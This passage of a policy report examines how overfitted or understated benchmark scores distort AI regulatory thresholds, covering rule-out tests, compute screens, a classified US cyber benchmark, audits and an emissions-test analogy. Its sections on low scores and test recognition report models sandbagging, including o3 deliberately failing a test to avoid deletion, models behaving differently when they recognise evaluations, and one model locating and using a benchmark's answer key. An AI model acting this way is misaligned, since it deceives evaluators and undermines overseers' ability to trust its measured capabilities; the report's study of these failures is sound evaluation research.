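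One of Anthropic's tests for this checkpoint was a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, about 45 tasks that engineers had judged would take more than an hour. Anthropic set the threshold at solving half of them, averaged over ten attempts. Claude Opus 4 fell short, and Anthropic counted this as evidence that the model had not yet reached the checkpoint. Anthropic also ran several unpublished tests of AI research, so the decision didn't rest on SWE-bench alone.

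This is a full rule-out test, and its questions and solutions were public. Memorised solutions would have raised the score and made stricter treatment more likely, while faulty tasks would have lowered it and made false reassurance more likely. OpenAI later found many faulty tasks in the same benchmark. The test also had only 45 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points. Repeating the attempts doesn't remove the part of that error that comes from the choice of tasks.

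Anthropic made the opposite kind of decision about weapons, putting stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had passed that threshold. This kind of policy requires a company to show that a model is below the threshold before relying on weaker safeguards. An inflated score then leads at worst to unnecessary safeguards, as long as the company acts on its doubts.

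Outside evaluators have also relied on benchmarks. In 2026, METR used OpenAI's own scores to help rule out the "Critical" level of AI self-improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol.

No single public score automatically decided the outcome in any of these cases, but that doesn't mean public scores had no effect. If a company runs six tests and only the public one gives a worrying result, its staff may reasonably decide that the model has memorised the answers. They may also decide this too quickly when a launch is due. Frameworks that rely on judgement let people correct for overfitting, which fixed triggers don't, but outsiders then have to trust those people.

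### The secret threshold

The US government has come closest to a real score trigger. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. It also required them to determine the threshold at which a model should become a "covered frontier model".

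The order gives the decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency that intercepts communications and protects government secrets. The director must consult other officials. The wording doesn't make clear whether the director must designate every model above the threshold or can make exceptions.

Designation brings no compulsory duties under the order, however capable the model is. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. If so, it can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

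A published score can't trigger designation either, because designation depends on the government's own test. A company's announcement that its model had solved every task in a public hacking benchmark might well attract the NSA's attention, but it wouldn't replace that test. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer can ask about a model before it is finished, so it might start reusing the test by getting feedback on several versions.

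### What has happened since August

The White House met its deadline, and an official told reporters on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House didn't publish the framework for cooperating with companies, though many people expected it to because the order classifies the benchmarking process but not that framework.

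Officials then met a larger group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements and didn't disclose how it would evaluate the models. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

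Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying the test stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Classification also keeps the questions off the web, which should reduce contamination. But Hickok objects to how much else is hidden. Companies that take part will presumably learn how their own models scored, but the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Smaller companies and outside researchers can't find out where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently.

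Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's questions private but making its design public. The NSA's test is much more secret than that, and the public knows only that it concerns advanced cyber capabilities. Nobody outside the scheme can check it for faulty tasks, and Epoch AI's experience with FrontierMath suggests that a private test can contain many of them for a long time.

The administration has since turned to commitments that don't depend on a test score. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on what the president now calls "super intelligence". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check the controls. Trump called the accord morally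 binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those standards may eventually include test scores, but the companies still have to decide what their auditors should measure.

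## What does a wrong score do to a threshold?

An overfitted score is too high by definition. This can make some rules about dangerous AI too strict, but under other rules it can let unsafe models through. Rules can also give developers a reason to want scores that are too low.

### Which errors let danger through?

Under the imaginary law that sends any model scoring 60% or more on a hacking test to a government laboratory, the dangerous error is a score that is too low. For a hospital system that needs 90% to be approved, it is a score that is too high. The table gives both errors for each type of rule:

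| How the rule uses the score | If the score is too high | If the score is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A harmless model comes under the rule | A dangerous model escapes it |
| Pass mark | An unsafe model gets approval | A good model fails |
| Rule-out test | The developer pays for tests or safeguards it doesn't need | The developer misses a dangerous ability |
| Comparison with the most advanced models | The model may come under the rule wrongly, and rivals may escape it | The model may escape the rule |

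When a rule compares models with each other, one developer's inflated score can change another developer's duties. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Suppose two models would each score 70% on fresh questions, but the first trained on leaked answers and scores 78%. The second model still scores 70%, so it appears to be eight points behind the leader, and its developer can argue that the extra duties don't apply. If both scores were inflated by the same amount, the gap between them would not change.

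Companies make similar comparisons in their own safety work. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry group of AI developers, explains that a company may accept a new model as safe if it scores consistently lower on relevant benchmarks than an older model already judged safe. This comparison is dangerous if the older model's score is inflated. If that score was inflated from 50% to 58%, a new model with an accurate score of 56% would look weaker, although it was six points stronger.

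The Forum lists MMLU, GPQA and SWE-bench among the benchmarks commonly used for this purpose. All three are public, and leaked questions or practice with the format have raised some models' scores on them. The Forum does list checking training data for test questions as good practice.

### The chance of reaching a threshold

Whether a model ends up on the wrong side of a threshold depends on its true accuracy *p*, the inflation *b*, the threshold *T* and the standard error σ of the score. The chance that its score reaches the threshold is about

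Φ( ( *p* + *b* − *T* ) / σ )

Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard errors into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1) is about 16%. If the score is too low, *b* is negative.

Take a threshold of 60%, a model with a true accuracy of 55% and a test with 500 questions. The standard error is about 2.2 points, so without inflation the model is a little over two standard errors short and has about a 1% chance of reaching 60%. Three points of inflation raise the chance to 18%, and five points raise it to 50%. A test with ten times as many questions gives very different results:

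| Inflation (points) | Chance of reaching 60% with 500 questions | With 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Almost 0% |
| 3 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 82% | 99.8% |

More questions help only while the inflation is smaller than the model's distance from the threshold. If the inflation is larger, more questions make the wrong result more certain.

The same is true of a test that is long enough by ordinary statistical standards. To tell a model with a true accuracy of 55% from one with 60%, with a 5% chance of error for each, a test needs

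*n* = ( 1.645 × [ √(0.55 × 0.45) + √(0.60 × 0.40) ] / 0.05 )²

questions, which is about 1,100. The 1.645 is there because a normally distributed score will be more than 1.645 standard errors above its average 5% of the time. The dividing line has to be halfway between the two models, at about 57.5%, since a model exactly on the line will reach it half the time however long the test is. If the weaker model's score is five points too high, it will look just like the stronger one and cross the line about 95% of the time. No number of extra questions will separate them.

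The same arithmetic applies to scores that are too low. A model with a true accuracy of 65% has about a 99% chance of reaching the 60% trigger on 500 questions. That chance falls to 50% if something lowers its score by five points, and to about 1% if something lowers it by ten.

Pass marks are also weaker when developers can retake the test. A clinical system that truly gets 87% of cases right has about a 2% chance of reaching a 90% pass mark on 500 cases. If its developer can make 20 attempts, each with new cases, it has about a 37% chance of passing at least once, even though each test is fair. If its score were inflated by three points, it would have a 50% chance of passing on the first attempt. Once approved, it would misjudge about 30 more patients in every thousand than a system that truly gets 90% right.

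Inflation doesn't change the outcome for most models. Leaving chance aside, five points change it only for models whose true accuracy is between 55% and 60%. But leading models often have very similar scores, so several of them may be close to the threshold. Greater inflation also widens the range of models affected. Leaked questions may have added nine points to one model's GPQA score, while the inflation typical of Kaggle contests is a fraction of a point.

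### When developers want a low score

Although a high place on a leaderboard attracts customers and investors, a score above a trigger brings inspections and delays. The developer therefore has a reason to prefer a lower score and may report its worst-scoring version instead of its best. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds, which directly limit the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, similarly give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

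The two incentives can limit each other. If a law uses the same scores that companies advertise, a developer can't easily claim to lead the field while telling the regulator that its model is mediocre. This check is weaker if the advertised score and the one given to the regulator come from different test conditions, since changing only the scaffold has moved some models' scores by more than ten points. The check is absent for abilities that no company advertises, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

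The model itself may also underperform. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) describes a 2025 case in which OpenAI's model o3 read that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers to a chemistry test and then submitted enough wrong ones to fail, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

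More capable models may be more prone to this. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that models that reasoned and followed instructions better were easier to make underperform. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report also considers whether a model might choose to underperform. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company suggests that a model might want to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring.

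The clearest cases of sandbagging come from experiments in which researchers gave the model a reason to do badly. These experiments show that sandbagging is possible, but not how often it has affected a real decision about a threshold. Even if it is rare, the possibility is a problem for a rule-out test because the developer relies on a low score.

Scores can also be too low without anyone trying to lower them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has filters that intercept risky requests, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that test questions flagged by these filters never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Most evaluators used a programming interface, which returned a refusal. They could then either send the question to the older model or count it as a failure.

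Suppose filters block a tenth of the questions in the hacking test and the model would otherwise score 65%. If the examiner counts the blocked questions as failures, the score is 58.5%, just under the trigger. That score reasonably measures the product with its filters working, but it understates what someone could do with the model after getting round them. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum describes testing versions with fewer safety restrictions as good practice for developers.

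### Models that recognise a test

Researchers also worry that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified 80% of evaluations, compared with 72% for its predecessor. O'Brien notes that it also became less likely to say so, mentioning that it was being tested in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

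Models' words may therefore show only part of what they recognise. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research that looked for signs of recognition inside a model and found them in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations.

The trend has continued in newer models. Anthropic's reviewers judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let that affect a substantive choice, in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found the ability to detect tests in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

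It is less clear how much recognition changes the results. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing such remarks made little or no difference to open-weight models' answers, and an experiment in which similar changes affected how often models acted covertly. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

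Whether a model recognises a test also depends on how realistic the test is. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that models did little better than chance at telling records of real coding work from realistic test runs of ordinary tasks. When asked, the same models could pick out tests of whether they would sabotage research. Tests for dangerous behaviour often need unusual scenarios, which are easier to recognise.

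Most of this evidence concerns how models choose to behave, such as whether they deceive people, rather than what they are able to do. Capability thresholds depend mainly on ability, so the evidence casts more doubt on claims that a model is well behaved than on its score in a hacking test. One outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches its developer's intentions, because the model seemed to recognise the test.

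Recognising a test can also raise a score. BrowseComp is a benchmark of difficult web research questions. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed from the style of the questions that it was taking this test, found the answer key and used it. An examiner who knows only that a model recognised the test therefore can't tell whether its score is too high or too low.

Repeating a test won't show whether its results are consistently too high or too low. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes in 5% of test runs, where the rule allows up to 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in real use, the real rate is 25%, well over the limit. Running more of these tests would still give about 5%, just as using more leaked questions would still give an inflated score. Examiners would need to compare the model's behaviour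 in tests with its behaviour in conditions close to real use.

### When the models pass every test

A rule-out test is useful only as long as models fail it. A company might argue that a novice can't make a biological weapon without help in the laboratory, and that its model gives poor laboratory advice. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies may take a result well below expert level as evidence that such an obstacle remains. Once the model performs like an expert, the company can no longer make that argument, but it still doesn't know whether the model would help a novice in practice.

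Anthropic has been in this position with biology. In a post on the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but the test results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either, which the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

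Public hacking tests have had the same problem. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its AI agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, the company considered those benchmarks useless. Armadin sells more realistic testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Slater also said researchers were still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment, so a perfect score on the public tests didn't show this either.

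Overfitting makes a saturated test even less useful. If a model gets 95% on a public set of virology questions, its developer may suspect that it memorised many of the answers. But a model that memorised answers may still have the knowledge, so the developer can't use the score to prove the ability or rule it out, and has to find another test.

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the maximum score on tests that Anthropic had used to rule out the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's job. The company then relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who didn't think the model could do the job. Their opinion is relevant evidence, but outsiders have much less reason to trust it than a test result, because they work for Anthropic.

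METR estimated the same model's 50% time horizon at 12 hours, but the upper end of the confidence interval was 60 hours. The model could reliably do all but about a dozen tasks in the test, so few tasks were hard enough to show where its ability ended. If a rule had applied to models with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, no one could have said with any confidence that this model was below the threshold.

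Later models have raised the same difficulty in other areas. In Anthropic's testing, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the test appeared to be saturated and relied on simulation, so the score wasn't enough to determine whether the model had reached the threshold. Mowshowitz points out in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's safety assessment of that model also couldn't rule out that it had reached various thresholds.

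Harder tests would give scores some room to rise again, but they are expensive. Suppose an examiner writes 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, and pays two people to attempt each one to get a human result for comparison. That is 3,200 hours of work, or $960,000 at $300 an hour, before the cost of designing the tasks. The leading models may saturate the test within months of its release. If progress continues at the pace of early 2026, by mid-2027 there may be no benchmark that can rule out dangerous abilities in the leading models.

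### Is it safer to overstate the danger?

Overstating a model's abilities may not matter much if companies respond to doubt with stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies responded this way in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum defends similar caution in deciding which models need closer study, arguing that missing a harmful ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

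Suppose that failing to protect a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as putting safeguards on a harmless one. The safeguards are then worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is more than 1 in 21, or about 5%. For the most serious risks, the ratio could be far higher than 20, so an even lower probability would justify them. If an inflated score leads a company to be too careful, the error is therefore fairly minor.

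The argument applies to triggers and rule-out tests, where a high score leads to more caution. It fails for a pass mark, where an inflated score puts an unsafe product on the market, and for a company that compares its new model with an older one whose score was too high. It also fails for sandbagging, because a convincing low score gives nobody a reason to be cautious.

Caution has drawbacks even where the argument for it holds. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks those blocks and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. This limits misuse, but biologists and security engineers outside that group may lose help with legitimate work. If the model's dangerous abilities have been overstated, that loss brings little benefit.

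A trigger also becomes less useful if too many models reach it. Suppose a government laboratory has 1,000 hours a year for inspections. If five models reach the trigger, it can spend 200 hours on each. If inflated scores cause another 15 to reach it, the laboratory can spend only 50 hours on each and is more likely to miss something in the five that needed attention. Inspecting all 20 out of caution could therefore be less safe than inspecting only those five.

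Uncertain evidence also makes it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help convince other companies and governments that they needed safeguards too, but it found that its own doubts about whether its models had reached the thresholds weakened the case. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments can entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but can leave society vulnerable if they wait for conclusive evidence.

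Caution is easiest when the safeguards are cheap. Anthropic introduced its stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost, but it expects that protections for more dangerous capabilities may be impossible for one company to provide alone. For example, a RAND report it cites found that the highest standard of security against theft by the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. If the safeguards don't yet exist, a company can't apply them as a precaution when it is unable to rule out that its model has crossed the next threshold. Anthropic responded in February 2026 by separating the measures it would take regardless of what others did from the more ambitious ones it recommended for the whole industry.

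## How can a rule allow for overfitting?

Lawmakers who distrust benchmark scores can try to improve the testing or base their rules on something else. The simplest alternative is training computation, which the EU and three American states already use as their first step.

### Computation instead of scores

A developer who wants to stay below a benchmark trigger may be able to lower a model's score without making the model much less capable. Heim and Koessler argue that computation is much harder to manipulate, because with a given design and training method, less computation produces a weaker model. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. And because computation is expensive, a high computation threshold exempts most start-ups and university groups. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $70 million. Fewer of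 these groups will be exempt as chips improve. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the $70 million run will cost about $7 million after seven years.

The main objection to training thresholds is that a model's ability increasingly comes from sources other than larger training runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points to "reasoning", in which a model does more computation on each question when someone uses it. Training thresholds don't obviously count that computation. When Caputo wrote, some researchers thought ever-larger training runs were running out of data, though he acknowledged that others disagreed. His objection holds either way, because reasoning makes a model more capable even if larger training runs do too.

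Another source is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's answers. The small model gains some of the stronger one's ability with a fraction of the computation. A recital in the EU's AI Act counts the computation used to generate artificial training data but doesn't mention the computation that trained the stronger model.

Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as multiplying its training computation by 5 to 20. If so, an improved model trained with between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could match an unimproved model trained with 10²⁶. That whole range is below the American states' threshold, and its lower end is half the EU's threshold.

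According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), California's threshold would not have covered the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In US government tests, these models had been far more vulnerable than similar American models to hijacking and to jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). From 2027, California's Department of Technology must write a yearly report to inform decisions about changing the threshold.

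Heim and Koessler reply that training methods become more efficient gradually, so regulators have time to adjust. They also regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion. This view is less convincing for distillation, which a developer can choose deliberately. Although developers can't overfit a compute threshold, they can stay under one and still build a capable model.

### Screening first, testing second

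Heim and Koessler would attach only inexpensive duties, such as notifying the government and evaluating the model, to a compute threshold, and use capability tests to decide which expensive safeguards to require. Regulators could require a few precautions from the start, provided developers could drop them if testing showed they were unnecessary.

Other regulators also use thresholds to decide when a fuller assessment is needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society.

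Capability tests can correct the compute screen's false alarms but not its misses, because they are run only on the models it catches. If ten dangerous models appear in a year, the screen catches eight, and the tests correctly identify 90% of those, about seven get safeguards. Perfect tests would raise that number only to eight. A two-stage rule therefore needs another way to cover models the screen misses, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model itself.

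Caputo doubts that regulators will use such powers widely. He expects the EU's compute threshold to matter more in practice than its legal status as a presumption suggests, because it provides a clear cutoff and the Commission's AI Office has limited resources. Overfitting remains a problem at the second stage, where an inaccurate score can determine which safeguards a model gets.

### Tests that the government keeps

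A government can write its own test and keep the questions secret, as the US does with its classified test of hacking ability. Unless the questions leak, developers can't train on them. The think tank IAPS welcomed the classified benchmarks, the process for identifying covered models and closer coordination with industry as a step towards managing security risks more systematically.

Hickok objects that outsiders can't contest the results. When the US government approves drugs, checks vehicle safety or issues environmental permits, it relies on some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The classified scheme gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Hickok also cites news reports that the administration asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian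 testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

The American scheme is also voluntary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentator's newsletter Amuse on X. Compulsory review would prevent developers from opting out, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether the test was sound.

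A government could meet much of Hickok's objection by publishing the test's design and letting outside experts with security clearance check the questions.

### Auditors and licensed verifiers

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois's yearly independent audits as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer must give its auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it publishes.

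Access to the training data and test logs could help an auditor detect overfitting. The auditor could search the training data for test questions and use the logs to count how many versions the developer had tried.

But under the Illinois law, auditors check companies against the companies' own standards, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains. They don't have to judge whether a company chose good tests. Suppose a company's framework requires no further study of a model that scores below 20% on a virology test. If a model scores 15%, the auditor can confirm that the company followed its framework, even if faulty questions lowered the score. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but the state dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

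The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest companies. Their licensed verifiers would judge whether the risk controls were good enough for each model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and a company that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

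Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and campaigns for this approach, argues that AI changes too fast for a law to prescribe one testing method. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved unreliable. This flexibility would help against overfitting, since a verifier could stop using a benchmark as soon as its answers leaked.

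The newsletter Amuse on X warns that a shortage of licensed verifiers could force new companies to wait longer than they can. The bill would require verifiers only for the very largest companies, so this is a weak objection for now. Gottheimer objects that third-party audits alone aren't enough.

Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem. The developer would hire the verifier, so the verifier would have a reason to avoid upsetting its client. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry, but a verifier might approve a dangerous model before a report came out.

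Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time. For example, if a developer tests 20 versions of a model on a benchmark and keeps no record of the 19 it rejects, an auditor a year later can't work out how much luck contributed to the published score.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) supports California's approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence while government bodies check their claims. Even this approach requires good evaluators, and *Trust but Verify* says California needs to strengthen its system for assessing models.

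### Should benchmarks count as evidence at all?

More testing won't help if the tests measure the wrong thing. Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024 on problems with benchmarks. They grouped the problems into nine kinds, including contamination, poor documentation, commercial pressure and tests that don't measure what their makers say they do.

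For example, one model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to detect chest drains. Drains are the usual treatment, and many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had one. When researchers removed the images with drains, the model's performance dropped by more than 20%. A private test set of similar images would not have revealed the problem.

Eriksson and colleagues also cite two studies that show how little readers can check. In one, only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing the results, and no more than ten involved repeated tests or reported statistical significance. In the other, the developers of only nine out of 30 models reported how much their training data overlapped with the test data.

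The review concludes that benchmarks are not currently suitable as the only, or even the main, source of the assurances that policymakers want. It looked for papers that criticised benchmarks, so it can't show how common each problem is. It calls for a standard way to judge which benchmarks deserve trust, and recommends developing other methods, such as red-teaming, alongside benchmarks. It does not propose a ban. These views are the authors' own, not the Commission's.

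*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether common benchmarks cover the dangers that the EU's Code of Practice addresses. It collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, and used an AI model to sort them by the abilities and tendencies they tested. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts.

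| Risk in the EU Code | Questions linked to it | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of these threats |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 16 on autonomy or reasoning about itself |

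No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. Even the 88% for manipulation is misleading, since most of those questions ask for facts. Prandi and colleagues counted them because a wrong answer could be a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as true.

The choice of benchmarks affects these results. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, although coding ability is relevant to both hacking and AI research, and SecureBio, a specialist test they had found in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. Their figure of 115,700 MMLU questions is about seven times the number in the benchmark's development, validation and test sets, probably because it includes practice questions distributed with them. The inflated count distorts the percentages, but it can't explain why so few questions concern weapons or hacking.

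The study is strong evidence against using general benchmarks to prove that a model is safe, but weaker evidence against using specialist tests. Excluding all benchmarks would leave regulators more dependent on laboratory trials and expert opinion, which are slow and often inconclusive. A law could treat a high score on a public benchmark as a reason to examine a model more closely, without ever exempting a developer from further testing because of a low score.

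### What the experts preferred

In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts about many of these choices for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). They invited 379 people, including 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts. The 166 who took part came from universities, governments, companies and civil society. Each rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

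| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Evaluators should check systems against thresholds at regular intervals | 1.41 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a system needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
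| Regulators should not use compute thresholds alone to judge a risk unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems for closer study | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training computation | 0.28 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

These preferences fit a two-stage rule with outside verification, though support for the compute stage was modest. The experts disagreed most about the statement that some thresholds should use training computation. On using training computation to identify systems for closer study, respondents from companies averaged −0.17 and everyone else averaged 0.79.

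The experts also agreed, with a rating of 1.21, that the limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply. They gave the same rating to using those thresholds to decide on safeguards, so they wanted rules based on capability but doubted the available tests. They gave a lower rating, 0.62, to the idea that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative.

The survey has limits as a guide to policy. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that this omission may have implied that they were. The survey also predates the three state laws and the current generation of models.

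### How large a margin?

If a rule uses a score, its drafters have to decide how much error to allow for. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that a regulator should first state the failure rate it would accept, and a tester should then show the system's rate is below it. Aviation works this way. For a critical function such as flight control, regulators permit a failure probability of one in a billion per hour.

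A limit on a system's failure rate implies a minimum number of tests. If a system passes all of *n* independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails no more than once in 1,000 cases therefore requires about 3,000 tests without a failure.

Levy and Perl use a more elaborate method, which makes small random changes to a system's inputs and estimates how often those changes would cause a mistake. They demonstrate it on automatic braking in cars. The method is better suited to deciding whether to approve such products than to testing for dangerous abilities, because it doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

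A cautious trigger is set below the level of ability that worries lawmakers. The imaginary hacking law has a 500-question test and a 60% trigger. To have a 95% chance of catching a model whose true accuracy is 60%, lawmakers would have to lower the trigger to about 56.4%. To also allow for a developer holding its score down by five points, they would have to lower it to 51.4%. But the law would then also have about a 95% chance of covering an honestly tested model whose true accuracy is only 55%.

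A pass mark needs a margin in the other direction. If a hospital system should get 90% of cases right, the same allowance for chance raises the pass mark on a 500-case test to about 92.2%.

Allowing for overfitting is harder to justify, because overfitting varies between developers. If a regulator adds three more points to the threshold because scores are typically inflated by three, an honest developer needs a better product to pass than a rival that trained on the questions. The regulator would do better to reduce the inflation through better testing and reserve the margin for errors that affect all developers.

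### The margin in Europe's car tests

European regulators faced a similar problem with diesel cars. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted installing software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Many other manufacturers' diesel cars also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory.

The EU responded by adding a road test with portable measuring equipment. The laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre, but the European Commission let cars exceed it on the road. It multiplied the limit by a "conformity factor", which it later reduced:

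| Applied to new car models from | Conformity factor | Road limit (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 |

The Commission originally planned a factor of 1.5 for 2020. The part above 1 was meant to cover the uncertainty of the portable equipment. The first factor, 2.1, was larger because it also gave manufacturers time to improve their cars.

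Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court annulled them, ruling that the Commission had no power to weaken a limit set by the European Parliament and the Council. It left the factors in force for up to a year to give the EU time to replace them. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the ruling because the cities weren't entitled to bring the case. It therefore never decided whether the Commission had the power to set the factors.

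The lesson for drafters of AI rules is that a margin needs clear legal authority. The AI Act avoids some of the difficulty because it expressly lets the Commission change the compute threshold and supplement the benchmarks. A rule should also state separately how much of the margin is for measurement error and how much is a temporary concession to industry. Even with a generous margin, the road test improved on the laboratory test because it measured cars in conditions much closer to normal driving.

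### Fresh questions and full records

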